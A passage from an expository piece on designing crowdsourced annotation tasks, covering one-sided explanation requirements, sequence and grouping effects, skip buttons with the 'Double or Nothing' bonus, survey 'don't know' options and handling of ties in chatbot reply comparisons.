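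$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

By this formula, an eight-word sentence needs at least 12 syllables to reach grade five. That rules out "good hint", but it doesn't check whether the reason is true or relevant to the diagram. The rule makes answering "yes" take more effort, but workers choose whether to put any of that effort into thinking.

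Mandel and colleagues predicted that one-sided explanation would work best of all their methods for encouraging careful thought. They expected workers who wanted to save effort to choose "No", and conscientious workers to think harder about whether "Yes" was right. In the 2020 version, they describe "No" as more of a default, which workers would leave only after some thought, and they expect the rule to filter out tired workers as well as lazy ones.

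A simple model covers both kinds of worker. Suppose an annotator thinks an item is acceptable with probability $p$, values being right at $v$ (out of pride, say, or fear of losing the payment), and finds writing an explanation as unpleasant as losing $e$. Saying "yes" is worthwhile if $pv - e$ is greater than $(1-p)v$, which means

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{e}{2v}$$

If avoiding the writing matters half as much to annotators as being right, they should say "yes" only when they are more than 75% sure. If it matters as much as being right, they should never say "yes". When both answers need an explanation, the writing effort is the same either way, so the threshold stays at 50%.

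Mandel and colleagues hoped that an annotator about to say "yes" would look at the item again, but the model leaves out this benefit. Unlike a higher threshold, a second look would catch some wrong approvals without losing many right ones.

Requiring an explanation only for "Yes" answers also makes positive gold questions more useful. These questions can't catch someone who always clicks "Yes", but the requirement makes clicking "No" every time the laziest strategy, and a single positive gold question catches that.

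### One-sided against two-sided explanations

For Experiment 3, Mandel and colleagues recruited 92 participants, who completed 152 tasks. Both versions included fake gold, and the only planned difference was whether "No" also required an explanation.

They report precision, the positive rate and the number of "yes" answers that survived the filter. The other counts below follow from those figures. (The count of about 17 is probably 16.5, because of a half mark like the one in Experiment 1.)

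| Measure | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Answers kept, "yes" or "no" | 107 | 114 |
| "Yes" answers kept | 11 | 37 |
| Workers who gave them | 8 | 17 |
| Correct "yes" answers | 8 | about 17 |
| Wrong "yes" answers | 3 | about 20 |
| Precision | 73% | 45% |
| Positive rate | 10.3% | 32.5% |

The difference in precision could easily be due to chance. Mandel and colleagues report p = 0.12 from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the expected direction. They chose it because they wanted to know whether the one-sided rule was better. But they used two-tailed tests elsewhere, and a two-tailed test on these counts gives about 0.17.

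The difference in the positive rate is much more convincing, with a published p below 0.001. That calculation assumes all 221 answers were independent, which they weren't. If about 30 people gave them, and answers from the same person were correlated at 0.3, as assumed earlier, p would be nearer 0.02.

Mandel and colleagues conclude that workers who had to explain only their "yes" answers were much more careful about where they said "yes". These workers did say "yes" less often, but people trying to avoid filling in a text box would do the same.

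The fall in the positive rate removed mostly wrong approvals. Wrong "yes" answers dropped from about 18% of all answers to 3%, while correct ones dropped from about 15% (17 of 114) to 7% (8 of 107). The one-sided rule therefore found roughly half as many acceptable hints per answer, though this difference isn't statistically significant.

The one-sided rule doesn't seem to have worked mainly by excluding more people. If each task had one gold question of each kind, the 152 tasks contained about 670 real questions, so the filter discarded about two thirds of the answers. But it kept almost equal numbers of answers from the two versions. Unless far more tasks went to one version than the other, the filter removed a similar share of answers from each, and the difference in "yes" answers arose among people who had passed.

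### Did the annotators judge better?

Mandel and colleagues don't calculate d-prime, but the reconstructed counts give an estimate for any assumed share of acceptable hints. If 20% of the hints were acceptable, for example, the one-sided workers would have had a recall of 37% and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, compared with 75% and 22% for the two-sided workers.

| Assumed share acceptable | d-prime, one-sided | d-prime, two-sided | Threshold ($c$), one-sided | Threshold ($c$), two-sided |
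|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

If a fifth of the hints were acceptable, the two groups judged them about equally well. If the share was higher, the one-sided workers did better, and if it was 15%, they did much worse.

The other results help to narrow the range. About 15% of the two-sided workers' answers were correct approvals, so at least that share of the hints they saw must have been acceptable. A share of exactly 15% would mean that they missed almost nothing, which is hard to believe on a task this difficult. (The estimate is also very unstable there. Counting 16.5 correct answers instead of 17 lowers the two-sided d-prime from 3.3 to 2.6.)

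People who approve hints at random have a precision equal to the share of hints that are acceptable. Workers with fake gold alone had a precision of about 28% across three experiments. They were presumably at least slightly better than random, so probably fewer than 28% of the hints were acceptable.

Within that range, either group could have been the better judges. Even if the share were known to be 20%, the standard error of the difference between the two d-primes would be about 0.5, so a fairly large improvement could have gone unnoticed. We therefore can't tell from the data whether one-sided explanation improved discrimination, though it did come with a much stricter threshold, whichever share we assume.

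Scoring the "no" answers would have removed the need to guess the share. Only 173 of them passed the filter, fewer answers than Mandel and colleagues scored for Experiment 4.

Writing reasons may also help in general, a possibility that the comparison with two-sided explanation leaves open. The rise in correct approvals in Experiment 2 suggests that it does help. Precision was also higher with two-sided explanation (45%) than with fake gold alone (28%), though different people took part. Perhaps writing reasons improved the workers' judgement, and having to write them only for "yes" also made the workers stricter. An experiment comparing all three versions could test this.

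### When the stricter list is worth having

Across Experiments 2 and 3, workers with one-sided explanations gave 26 approvals that passed the filter, and 21 were correct, a precision of 81% with a plausible range of roughly 61% to 93%. An AI tutor that picked at random from these approvals would give a stuck child an unsuitable hint about one time in five. Mandel and colleagues accept that the results aren't quite ready for direct use and suggest that experts confirm the crowd's approvals instead of working out the constraints from scratch.

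If an expert is going to check every approval, two-sided explanation may be the better choice. In Experiment 3, an expert checking the two-sided list would have gone through 37 approved hints to find about 17 good ones, or 2.2 checks per good hint. With the one-sided list, the expert would have needed 1.4 checks per good hint but found only eight. The tasks cost about $141 before Amazon's fees, so if each version received half of them, each good hint cost about $9 with one-sided explanation and $4 with two-sided. The one-sided rule makes most sense when nobody will check the list before the AI system uses it, or when an expert's time is very expensive.

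### When flagging a mistake takes more work

A much larger experiment required the extra effort for "no" answers instead. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a suggested value for a particular year and category, such as emissions from purchased electricity, and said whether the value was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong, and experts had already established the right values.

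The researchers randomly varied three things. Half of the annotators had to type the correct value whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong, while the other half only had to flag it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the annotators could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the basic £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

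People who had to type a correction flagged significantly fewer suggestions. They accepted more of the wrong ones, but they also challenged fewer of the right ones. We would expect this if they needed to be surer before flagging anything.

Requiring corrections had a small and, if anything, positive effect on accuracy. Annotators who had to supply corrections handled 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for those who didn't (p = 0.028). The difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for annotators' demographics, attitudes and time on the task. Beck and colleagues describe only a weak tendency for annotators to save effort by leaving errors unreported.

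A stricter threshold for flagging probably isn't the whole explanation. Accuracy rose by two points even though people missed more errors, so the share of right suggestions that they wrongly challenged must have fallen by at least about five points. An annotator who goes back to the table for the correct value will sometimes find that the AI system's suggestion was right. Having to supply a correction may therefore have prevented some false alarms by making annotators read more closely, as Mandel and colleagues hoped an explanation would prevent wrong approvals.

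In their abstract, Beck and colleagues mention the missed errors but not the reduction in false alarms or the accuracy figures. The abstract of the version that Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* does the same. This emphasis is reasonable if annotators are meant to catch an AI system's mistakes. For someone who only wants the most accurate data set, requiring corrections did no measurable harm.

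### Money, first impressions and distrust of AI

The bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure, and neither did the first three suggestions. Typing a number did change people's answers, perhaps because it was certain and immediate, whereas only one person in ten could win the £0.75 bonus, making it worth 7.5 pence on average. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may already have been doing their best. Annotators caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required them to understand the labelling rules, and a bonus doesn't help people understand the rules.

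Attitudes to AI mattered more, and Beck and colleagues call them the strongest predictor of performance. The researchers surveyed people about AI and automation a week before the task, and 1,230 of them went on to check the tables. Those more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

But sceptical annotators also challenged more of the correct suggestions, so part of the difference again comes from a lower threshold for flagging. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured people inclined to flag: flagging all seven would have scored 57%, and accepting all seven 43%. If an AI system were right 95% of the time, the sceptics' extra false alarms could easily outweigh the extra errors they caught. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptical people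 may have differed in other ways too.

### Which answer should cost more?

In both experiments, annotators less often gave the answer that required extra work. On Riddle Books, that answer was "yes", and the AI system had fewer bad hints it could use. With the emissions tables, that answer would have stopped an AI system's mistake, and more mistakes were missed.

Beck and colleagues expected this based on survey research. Respondents who learn that a "yes" leads to a string of follow-up questions start saying "no", even when "yes" is true. One remedy is to ask all the opening questions before any follow-ups, so that respondents discover the pattern too late to use it.

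Requesters can easily create the same imbalance by accident. For instance, the annotators who listed what was missing from answers about news articles had nothing to list when they called an answer complete. They may well have been right most of the time, but they would still have chosen "complete" somewhat more often because it took less work. If annotators comparing two chatbot replies have to justify a preference but not a tie, the requester should expect too many ties.

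So the requester has to decide whether a wrong "yes" or a wrong "no" is worse before choosing which answer annotators must explain. If an AI system will act on every "yes", it makes sense to require explanations for "yes". If missing a good item is worse, Mandel and colleagues suggest requiring them only for "no". Annotators looking for harmful outputs should be able to flag one with a single click. Beck and colleagues recommend that a separate group correct the flagged items, so that annotators have no reason to avoid flagging.

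For cases in between, Mandel and colleagues mention the possibility of asking for explanations at random, with different probabilities for "yes" and "no". In the simple model above, if an explanation follows "yes" with probability $q_y$ and "no" with probability $q_n$, the annotator should say "yes" when

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(q_y - q_n)\,e}{2v}$$

Requiring explanations for 80% of "yes" answers and 30% of "no" answers would raise the threshold for answering "yes" half as much as requiring them for every "yes" and never for a "no". Mandel and colleagues didn't test this. The software would have to lock each answer before showing the text box. Otherwise, annotators could switch answers to see whether the box went away.

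Even then, a requester can't set the threshold precisely, because annotators differ in how much they dislike writing and how much they care about being right. Having to write eight words may lead some annotators to reject everything, even if others find it trivial. If otherwise careful annotators start rejecting positive gold items, which are known to be acceptable, the explanation is probably too demanding, and excluding those annotators would make the problem worse.

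## Does it help to show related items in succession?

Showing related items in succession (continuity) reduces annotators' work, because they have to take in a diagram, prompt or conversation only once before judging several things about it.

Experiments suggest that showing related items in succession can save time and make hard work feel easier, but they haven't shown that it makes answers more accurate. There is also good evidence that each item affects the answers to the next few. Grouping is probably worthwhile when the shared material takes much longer to understand than each new item, and even then the groups should usually be small.

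### One diagram, several hints

In the ordinary Riddle Books task, annotators had to interpret a new diagram for every question. In the continuity version, Mandel and colleagues kept the same diagram from one question to the next and highlighted each new hint. After the first question, an annotator might already know that the student had drawn the apples but not the grapes, and would only need to check the next hint against that.

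Mandel and colleagues took the idea from a 2014 paper by Walter Lasecki and colleagues, which they credit with showing that workers can do better on closely related tasks than on a series of unrelated ones. They think the likely reason is lower cognitive load. An annotator who doesn't have to rebuild their understanding of the diagram has more attention left for the hint. But an annotator paid a fixed amount per task can also use the saved effort to finish sooner, without judging any better. The continuity group in Experiment 2 was too small to show which of these happened.

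Some mistakes affect more answers when related items are shown in succession. If an annotator misreads a diagram that stays on the screen for six questions, all six answers may be wrong. If each question came with a new diagram, misreading one would affect only one answer.

Showing related items in succession also complicates gold questions. If a positive gold question has to share its diagram with the rest of the task, the requester can use only diagrams that have their own hint, at most about 100 of the 540. Annotators would also see a hint made for the diagram alongside hints picked at random. The random hints might look worse by comparison, so annotators might say "no" more often, and precision could rise without any closer reading.

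### Faster work, but not visibly better

*The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work* (Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015) seems to be the most direct test of interruptions. *How One Microtask Affects Another* (Newell and Ruths, 2016) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which workers answered a series of questions about an illustrated map. Some workers had to wait between questions or answer a question about a different map. These workers took longer to answer the next question, but the experiment didn't test whether their answers got worse.

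In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) looked at quality. They gave Mechanical Turk workers short editing jobs on sentences from research abstracts. An easy job was to find a word that appeared twice in a row, and a hard one was to paraphrase the sentence for a five-year-old.

In the first experiment, 183 people did three jobs in a row. Some did the same job on three sentences, while others did three different jobs on one sentence. The researchers compared performance on the last job, which was identical for everyone at the same difficulty level.

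| Measure on the last job | Same job, three sentences | Three jobs, same sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Time, easy job | 14.9 s | 18.5 s |
| Rated mental demand, hard job | 4.95 | 3.85 |

When editors kept the same sentence, hard work felt less demanding, but they weren't significantly faster or better at it. Continuity may help more on Riddle Books, because the editors had to switch either the job or the sentence, whereas annotators who judge several hints for one diagram keep both the question and the diagram.

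A second experiment, with 173 people, kept the sentence the same throughout. The last job took 46 seconds on average after two jobs of similar difficulty, 61 seconds after two jobs of a different difficulty, and 65 seconds with no earlier jobs. Earlier work on the same sentence hardly helped unless those jobs were of similar difficulty.

A preliminary test suggests why. People who had just checked a sentence for errors such as a missing capital or a repeated word did worse than chance on a quiz about its meaning. An annotator who skims a diagram for the first hint will likewise take in little that they can reuse for the second.

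The last experiment measured how quickly 201 people got started on a hard job. Those who had already done two moderately difficult jobs on the same sentence began typing after 16 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for those who hadn't. But they had already read the sentence, and the total time for the hard job didn't differ significantly.

Cai and colleagues found no difference in quality in any of the three experiments. But each group had only about 30 to 45 people, and the researchers judged each person on a single job, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

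Other evidence suggests that switching can cause mistakes. Newell and Ruths describe an experiment in which workers were slower and less accurate just after changing to a different kind of task. A bonus for fast, correct work improved both speed and accuracy. The experiment applies less directly to annotators who answer the same question about each diagram.

### How earlier items change later answers

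Newell and Ruths also ran their own experiments, which give the clearest evidence that showing related items in succession has a downside. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to give five descriptive labels to each of ten images. The first five images showed food for one group of 119 people, and things like dance, sport and music for another 119. Both groups then labelled the same five pictures of meals from around the world.

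To measure how far the groups' labels differed, the researchers used the total variational distance:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities that a worker in each group gives the response $x$. The distance is 0 if the two groups respond in exactly the same way and 1 if their responses never overlap. Calculating it directly from word counts can exaggerate the difference badly, because many words turn up only once or twice. Newell and Ruths therefore trained a simple classifier to guess, from someone's labels for the last five images, which group they were in. If the classifier is right with probability $\eta$, then

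$$\theta \geq 2\eta - 1$$

It was right about 76% of the time, so the distance was at least 51%. In a second experiment, which compared food with kitchen objects, the distance was at least 31%. The effect faded from 28% on the first shared image to 12% on the fifth, where it was still statistically significant.

That is as large as the effect of telling workers what the study was supposedly about and making them repeat it back.

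In the first experiment, people who had started with pictures of food used fewer food words for the later meals than the other group did. The word "food" itself dropped the most, presumably because it no longer seemed worth mentioning after five pictures of dishes. The food words they did use were more varied and more specific.

Something similar could happen when annotators judge several chatbot replies to the same question. If every reply to a medical question leaves out the same important warning, annotators may focus on how the replies differ and overlook the omission. A yes-or-no question leaves less room for this than a free choice of words, so effects as large as 51% are unlikely.

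*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, a 2018 survey, argues for grouping related tasks because too much variety interrupts workers, and it cites Newell and Ruths in support. But Newell and Ruths's results are at least as good a reason to be cautious about grouping.

Sequence effects also appear in ordinary labels and ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found them in three crowdsourced data sets by checking whether people's successive answers were correlated. The effects went in both directions. Annotators can anchor on the previous item, so that a poor item pulls down the next score, or contrast the two, so that an average item looks good after a poor one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that judgements changed with the order of the items.

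If items come in random order, a requester can check without an answer key whether one judgment affects the next. Annotators who say "yes" more often after a "yes" than after a "no" may be anchoring on their previous answer. The requester has to compare answers within each annotator, because lenient annotators will have more "yes" answers in a row anyway. If the task groups hints by diagram, the requester also has to compare answers within each diagram, because some diagrams suit more hints than others.

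The easiest remedy is to shuffle the order separately for each annotator. If several people judge each item, much of the carry-over then averages out, whereas a fixed order helps or hurts the same items every time. Shuffling won't help when the whole set of items shifts annotators' standards, as ten terrible replies might.

### Boredom, breaks and difficulty

Long runs of similar items also get boring. Newell and Ruths describe a study in which workers given short diversions between tasks completed more tasks, and did so faster, with the largest benefit on mentally demanding work. This seems to conflict with the map experiment, where interruptions slowed people down. But a break in the middle of a group can make annotators forget what they have just worked out, while a break between groups does little harm because they are about to start on new material anyway. Requesters should therefore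 put breaks between diagrams or prompts.

However, people who do more work and do it faster aren't necessarily more careful. Breaks probably matter little in a task as short as Riddle Books. They are more relevant to people who compare chatbot replies for hours.

Another option is to order items by difficulty. In *Task Sequence Design*, Yin, Chen and Sun found that workers did a task about equally well whether an easier or a harder one came before it. But a newer experiment on work other than annotation, *What's in a Queue?* (2026), found that workers who had to do the easy jobs first made about 30% fewer errors than those who had to take jobs in order of arrival or could choose their own order.

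When workers could choose the order, though, risk-loving people tended to start with easy jobs, and they also made more errors. A requester who only watched what workers chose could easily conclude that starting with easy jobs was a bad idea.

This is hard to apply to AI outputs because requesters often don't know which items are difficult until people have judged them. A run of easy items may also affect annotators' standards if nearly all the answers are "yes".

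### Several replies to one prompt

In work on chatbots, the most common way to show related items in succession is to have annotators rank several replies to one prompt, as OpenAI did in 2022. The contrast between replies does less harm here than in a rating task, because annotators are supposed to compare them. An annotator who becomes stricter after reading an excellent reply can still put the others in the right order.

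The first reply can still influence what an annotator looks for in the rest. If it has a long list of references, for example, the others may seem poorly researched. Shuffling the replies for each annotator helps with this too.

The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine outputs also contain less information than 36 independent ones, because they all depend on one person's reading of one prompt. OpenAI found that its reward model overfitted, or learned quirks of the data, when the company mixed comparisons from different prompts together for training. It got better results by keeping all the comparisons for a prompt in a single training step.

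Ranking replies doesn't show whether even the best one is acceptable. If annotators judge whether each reply is acceptable while looking at the whole group, a mildly harmful reply may look fine next to several appalling ones. For verdicts that decide what an AI system may do, it seems safer to show each reply separately, or at least to collect each verdict before the annotator sees the other replies.

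Having one annotator judge successive turns of a conversation saves even more reading, since each turn depends on everything before it. But the requester can't shuffle the turns. In Anthropic's 2022 project, the annotator's choice at one turn also decided how the conversation continued. Someone who chose a confident but wrong answer early might prefer later replies that agreed with it. To test for this, the requester could ask a second person to judge only the last turn, though that person would have to read the whole transcript for one label.

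Switching prompts every time gives the most independent answers. When the prompts are short, it also costs very little.

None of these experiments, including the 2026 one, randomly assigned annotators of chatbot replies to grouped or mixed prompts and then compared their accuracy.

### How large should a group be?

A simple calculation can help a requester choose a group size. Suppose an annotator needs $c$ seconds to understand the shared material and $i$ seconds to judge each new item. In a group of $g$ items, each answer takes $c/g + i$ seconds. If mistakes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the rule of thumb for several answers from one worker applies here too, and each answer is worth only $1/(1 + (g-1)\rho)$ of an independent one. The group size that gives the most independent answers per hour is then

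$$g^* = \sqrt{\frac{c}{i} \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

Survey researchers use the same formula to decide how many people to interview in each neighbourhood, with the cost of travelling there replacing the time it takes to read the diagram.

The following figures assume 60 seconds to understand a diagram and 20 seconds to judge each hint:

| Hints per diagram | Seconds per answer | Seconds per independent answer, $\rho$ = 0.1 | Seconds per independent answer, $\rho$ = 0.3 |
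|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 40 | 48 | 64 |
| 6 | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| 12 | 25 | 53 | 108 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few hints. The best group size is about five with the lower correlation. With the higher correlation, it is between two and three, and a group of 12 is worse than no grouping.

For chatbot replies, the best group size depends on how long the prompt takes to read compared with how long each reply takes. If the prompt takes ten seconds to read and each reply takes 40, the best size is between one and two even with the lower correlation, so there is little reason to group verdicts. If annotators spend five minutes reading a report before judging summaries that take 30 seconds each, the best size is nine or ten with the lower correlation and about five with the higher one.

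Requesters won't know the correlation in advance, but they can estimate it by having an expert check a few dozen complete groups and seeing whether the mistakes cluster. The formula treats carry-over as random error. If grouping makes annotators consistently stricter or more lenient, collecting more answers won't correct the shift. To detect it, requesters would have to compare grouped and separate judgements of the same items.

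## Does a skip button make answers more reliable?

Annotators will be unsure about some items, however the requester arranges them. If they have to answer anyway, they guess, and the requester can't tell the guesses from considered answers.

A skip button can keep guesses out of the data. It may also prompt annotators to consider how sure they are, which could improve the answers they do give. But it also lets them skip items they could have judged correctly with more effort.

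Experiments suggest that when annotators can skip items, the answers they do give are more accurate, at least if a bonus gives them a reason to skip. Part of that gain arises simply because people mostly skip hard items. Those skips also leave the requester with a data set that is easier than the real task.

### Skipping on Riddle Books

Mandel and colleagues hoped that their skip button would make workers stop to consider whether they were confident enough to answer. A new question replaced each skipped one, so skipping made the task slightly longer. Skipping therefore didn't help workers who were in a hurry, but they could still finish sooner by guessing.

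If an AI system may take only the actions annotators have approved, a skip also has much the same effect as a "no", because the system can't use the hint either way. The button can raise precision only if people skip when they would otherwise have guessed "yes". There is no sign that many people did this in Experiment 2, where the skip version kept more approvals than any other version, but the experiment was too small to settle the question.

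### A bonus that rewards skipping

A promise of no penalty doesn't give annotators a reason to skip. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a bonus that does. The requester hides some gold questions in the task and chooses a threshold, $T$, for how sure annotators should be before they answer. Each annotator starts with a small bonus. On every gold question, a correct answer multiplies the bonus by $1/T$, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. With $G$ gold questions, the total payment is

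$$\mu_{\min} + (\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min})\,T^G \prod_{i=1}^{G} \alpha_i$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ and $\mu_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible payments, and $\alpha_i$ is $1/T$, 1 or 0 for a correct answer, a skip or a wrong answer. The factor $T^G$ sets the starting bonus low enough that $G$ correct answers bring the payment exactly to the maximum.

To see why this works, suppose an annotator expects a bonus of $B$ from the other gold questions and is sure of their best answer to this one with probability $p$. If this question is gold, skipping it leaves them with $B$. Answering it gives them $B/T$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, or $pB/T$ on average. They should therefore answer if

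$$\frac{pB}{T} > B, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > T$$

If the question isn't gold, the choice doesn't affect the bonus. An annotator who can't tell which questions are gold should therefore follow the same rule on all of them. $B$ cancels out, so the rule doesn't depend on how much they stand to lose.

With three gold questions, a threshold of one half and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer. Suppose an annotator is choosing dog breeds from a list and is 90% sure of the first answer, 60% sure of the second and 30% sure of the third.

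| What the annotator does | Bonus if every answer is right | Chance of that | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips all three | 10 cents | certain | 10 cents |
| Answers the first | 20 cents | 90% | 18 cents |
| Answers the first two | 40 cents | 54% | 21.6 cents |
| Answers all three | 80 cents | 16.2% | 13 cents |

The best plan is to answer the two questions on which the annotator is more than 50% sure.

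A threshold of one half would be useless for yes-or-no verdicts, because someone with no idea is 50% sure of either answer. In a task on recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, Shah and Zhou multiplied the bonus by 1.5, which makes the threshold two thirds. A worker should then say "yes" if they are more than 67% sure that the photograph shows the bridge, "no" if they are less than 33% sure, and skip anything in between.

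A requester who mainly fears wrong approvals could set a separate threshold for each answer, for example by multiplying the bonus by 1.11 for a correct "yes" and by 2 for a correct "no". By the same derivation, annotators should then say "yes" only when they are more than 90% sure, and "no" when they are more than 50% sure. This would raise the threshold for approval without requiring written explanations, but Shah and Zhou didn't test it.

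### Why one mistake costs the whole bonus

Losing the whole bonus for one wrong answer seems harsh. An annotator who has a 90% chance of getting each of seven gold questions right will lose the bonus 52% of the time. If the answer key is wrong for even one gold question, every careful annotator could lose the bonus.

Shah and Zhou prove that no gentler rule can work if the requester also wants to pay only the minimum to someone whose every attempted gold answer is wrong. An annotator who is exactly $T$ sure must gain equally from answering and skipping, so

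$$T \times \text{pay if right} + (1 - T) \times \text{pay if wrong} = \text{pay if skipped}$$

Suppose that an annotator gets one gold question wrong and skips another. Every answer they attempted was wrong, so they get no bonus, and the right-hand side is zero. Since bonuses can't be negative, both payments on the left must be zero. The annotator therefore gets no bonus even if they answer the second question correctly. Repeating the argument extends this to any number of correct answers.

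The rule pays very little for guessing. In a yes-or-no task with three gold questions and an 80-cent maximum, a random guesser earns 10 cents on average. If each gold question had its own reward instead, the guesser would average 40 cents.

However, someone who skips everything keeps the starting bonus, which is about 24 cents with a threshold of two thirds. A requester can't avoid this without encouraging guessing, because annotators who earned nothing by skipping would have nothing to lose if they guessed. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) also recommends paying workers who choose "unsure", so that they answer honestly.

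### Did it work with real annotators?

Shah and Zhou tried the new bonus rule in nine Mechanical Turk tasks in 2013, including naming dog breeds, matching flags to continents and transcribing blurry text. In each task, 35 workers were paid under the rule and could skip questions, while another 35 had to answer everything and earned a fixed amount for each gold question they got right.

Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted, and in most tasks they cost slightly less. But skipping the questions they were unsure of would have reduced their errors even if they had taken no extra care.

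A fairer test is to compare the accuracy of several people's combined answers with and without a skip button. For the five multiple-choice tasks, the researchers took majority votes among three to 11 workers. In most cases the votes were more accurate when workers could skip, and the error rate often fell by half or more.

Removing guesses could produce a gain of that size on its own. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 50% chance of knowing the answer. If those who don't know have to guess, each person is right 75% of the time and the majority is wrong 16% of the time. If they skip instead, the final answer is wrong only when nobody knows and the requester then guesses wrong by tossing a coin, which happens 6% of the time. Without skipping, it would take nine people to do as well, so the skip option would save money even if the requester paid in full for every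 skip.

The experiments can't show whether the skip button also made workers think harder, because the bonus rule changed at the same time. Workers who could lose their whole bonus through one mistake may have looked more closely at every question. Testing the skip button with the ordinary bonus would have separated the two effects. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They didn't expect workers to understand the rule fully after a few minutes or to respond much to moderate changes in the amounts.

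### Who skips too little, and who skips too much

A skip button can't remove confident mistakes. Anthropic's annotators who preferred replies with broken links had no particular reason to feel unsure, and a Riddle Books worker who misunderstood what a hint was for might have answered every question confidently. In one set of simulations, Shah and Zhou included people who misjudge their own accuracy, and skipping still helped. But these simulated people were as likely to underrate their accuracy as to overrate it, so the simulations provide little evidence about a crowd that is generally overconfident.

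Careless annotators may never skip. *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (2016) calls workers who answer everything "greedy". If 20 of 100 annotators are greedy and careless, and the other 80 are careful and skip 30% of their items, the careless annotators' share of the answers rises from 20% to 26%. The paper's remedy is to estimate the share of greedy workers and adjust how the requester combines the answers. An expert may also never skip, because they know all the answers, so a requester still needs gold questions to tell experts from careless workers.

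Other annotators will skip more than they should because they dislike risk. If an annotator values money at its square root, doubling the bonus makes it only 1.41 times as valuable to them. They should then answer only when they are 71% sure, even though the requester set the threshold at 50%. The requester could correct for this by quadrupling the bonus instead, but would have to know the annotator's attitude to risk. Shah and Zhou think this matters little, because people who do dozens of small tasks a day can expect their luck to even out. By contrast, *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (2019) models workers who don't weigh probabilities rationally when they decide whether to skip.

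The derivation also leaves out the effort of judging an item. The Golden Gate Bridge task had 21 photographs, three of them gold, and a starting bonus of 5.9 cents. A worker who was 95% sure of every photograph would lose only about 0.7 cents on average by skipping one. That loss is enough to make a quick look worthwhile, but hardly enough for an item that takes a minute to understand. On a task like Riddle Books, the bonus would have to be much larger to stop workers from skipping hints they could have judged.

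### The survey debate on "don't know"

Survey researchers have long argued about whether a "don't know" option lets people avoid thinking about the question. Its supporters thought it would relieve people without opinions of the pressure to invent one. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, tested this in nine experiments within three household surveys and found that the option appealed most to the least educated respondents. They concluded that it encourages satisficing, or answering with less effort than a careful answer takes, since it reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest. Many survey organisations now leave it out.

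Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, reply that people without an opinion will guess if they can't say "don't know". They point out that when certain people say "don't know" more often, this fits both theories, because those people may be avoiding effort or may really not know.

The two theories predict different effects on the balance of opinion. If people who choose "don't know" have much the same views as everyone else, offering the option shouldn't change the balance. If they would otherwise guess, leaving the option out should pull the result towards 50–50. For example, if 70% of people with an opinion support a policy, and a fifth of all respondents guess, measured support will be 66%.

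Elkjær and Wlezien asked 4,810 Americans on Prolific about eight political issues and randomly chose which of them could answer "don't know". Offering the option changed the estimates on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points. The effects appeared mainly on less prominent issues and among people who knew less about politics. This supports their argument, but suggests that leaving the option out does little harm on familiar issues.

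Respondents who had the option were also more confident in the answers they gave. As with the error rates in the bonus experiments, we would expect this even if nobody thought harder, because the least confident people had opted out. One respondent answered "don't know" about the federal estate tax, later had to choose a side, and wrote to the researchers that they should treat the second answer as forced and invalid.

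For annotation, which argument is stronger depends on the task. A Riddle Books question has a right answer that the requester is paying the annotator to work out, so satisficing is a serious worry. When two chatbot replies are nearly equal, the annotator may not form a preference even with more effort, and requiring one then only adds a non-attitude to the data.

Skipping could also hide unpopular views. Elkjær and Wlezien cite Adam Berinsky's finding that "don't know" options let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on issues such as racial integration. An annotator who finds an offensive joke acceptable might skip it for the same reason.

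### Ties, "both bad" and "unsure"

Annotators who compare two replies may decline to choose because they think the replies are equally good, think neither is acceptable, or can't tell which is better. A single skip button records all three the same way, whereas separate buttons for "tie", "both bad" and "unsure" let the requester treat each differently.

Dropping ties exaggerates small differences. Suppose ten people compare replies A and B. Three prefer A, one prefers B, and six call it a tie. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two replies' scores depends heavily on what the requester does with those six:

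| Treatment of the six ties | Share preferring A | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% | 1.10 |
| Count each as half a vote for each reply | 60% | 0.41 |
| Make people choose, and all six pick A because it is longer | 90% | 2.20 |

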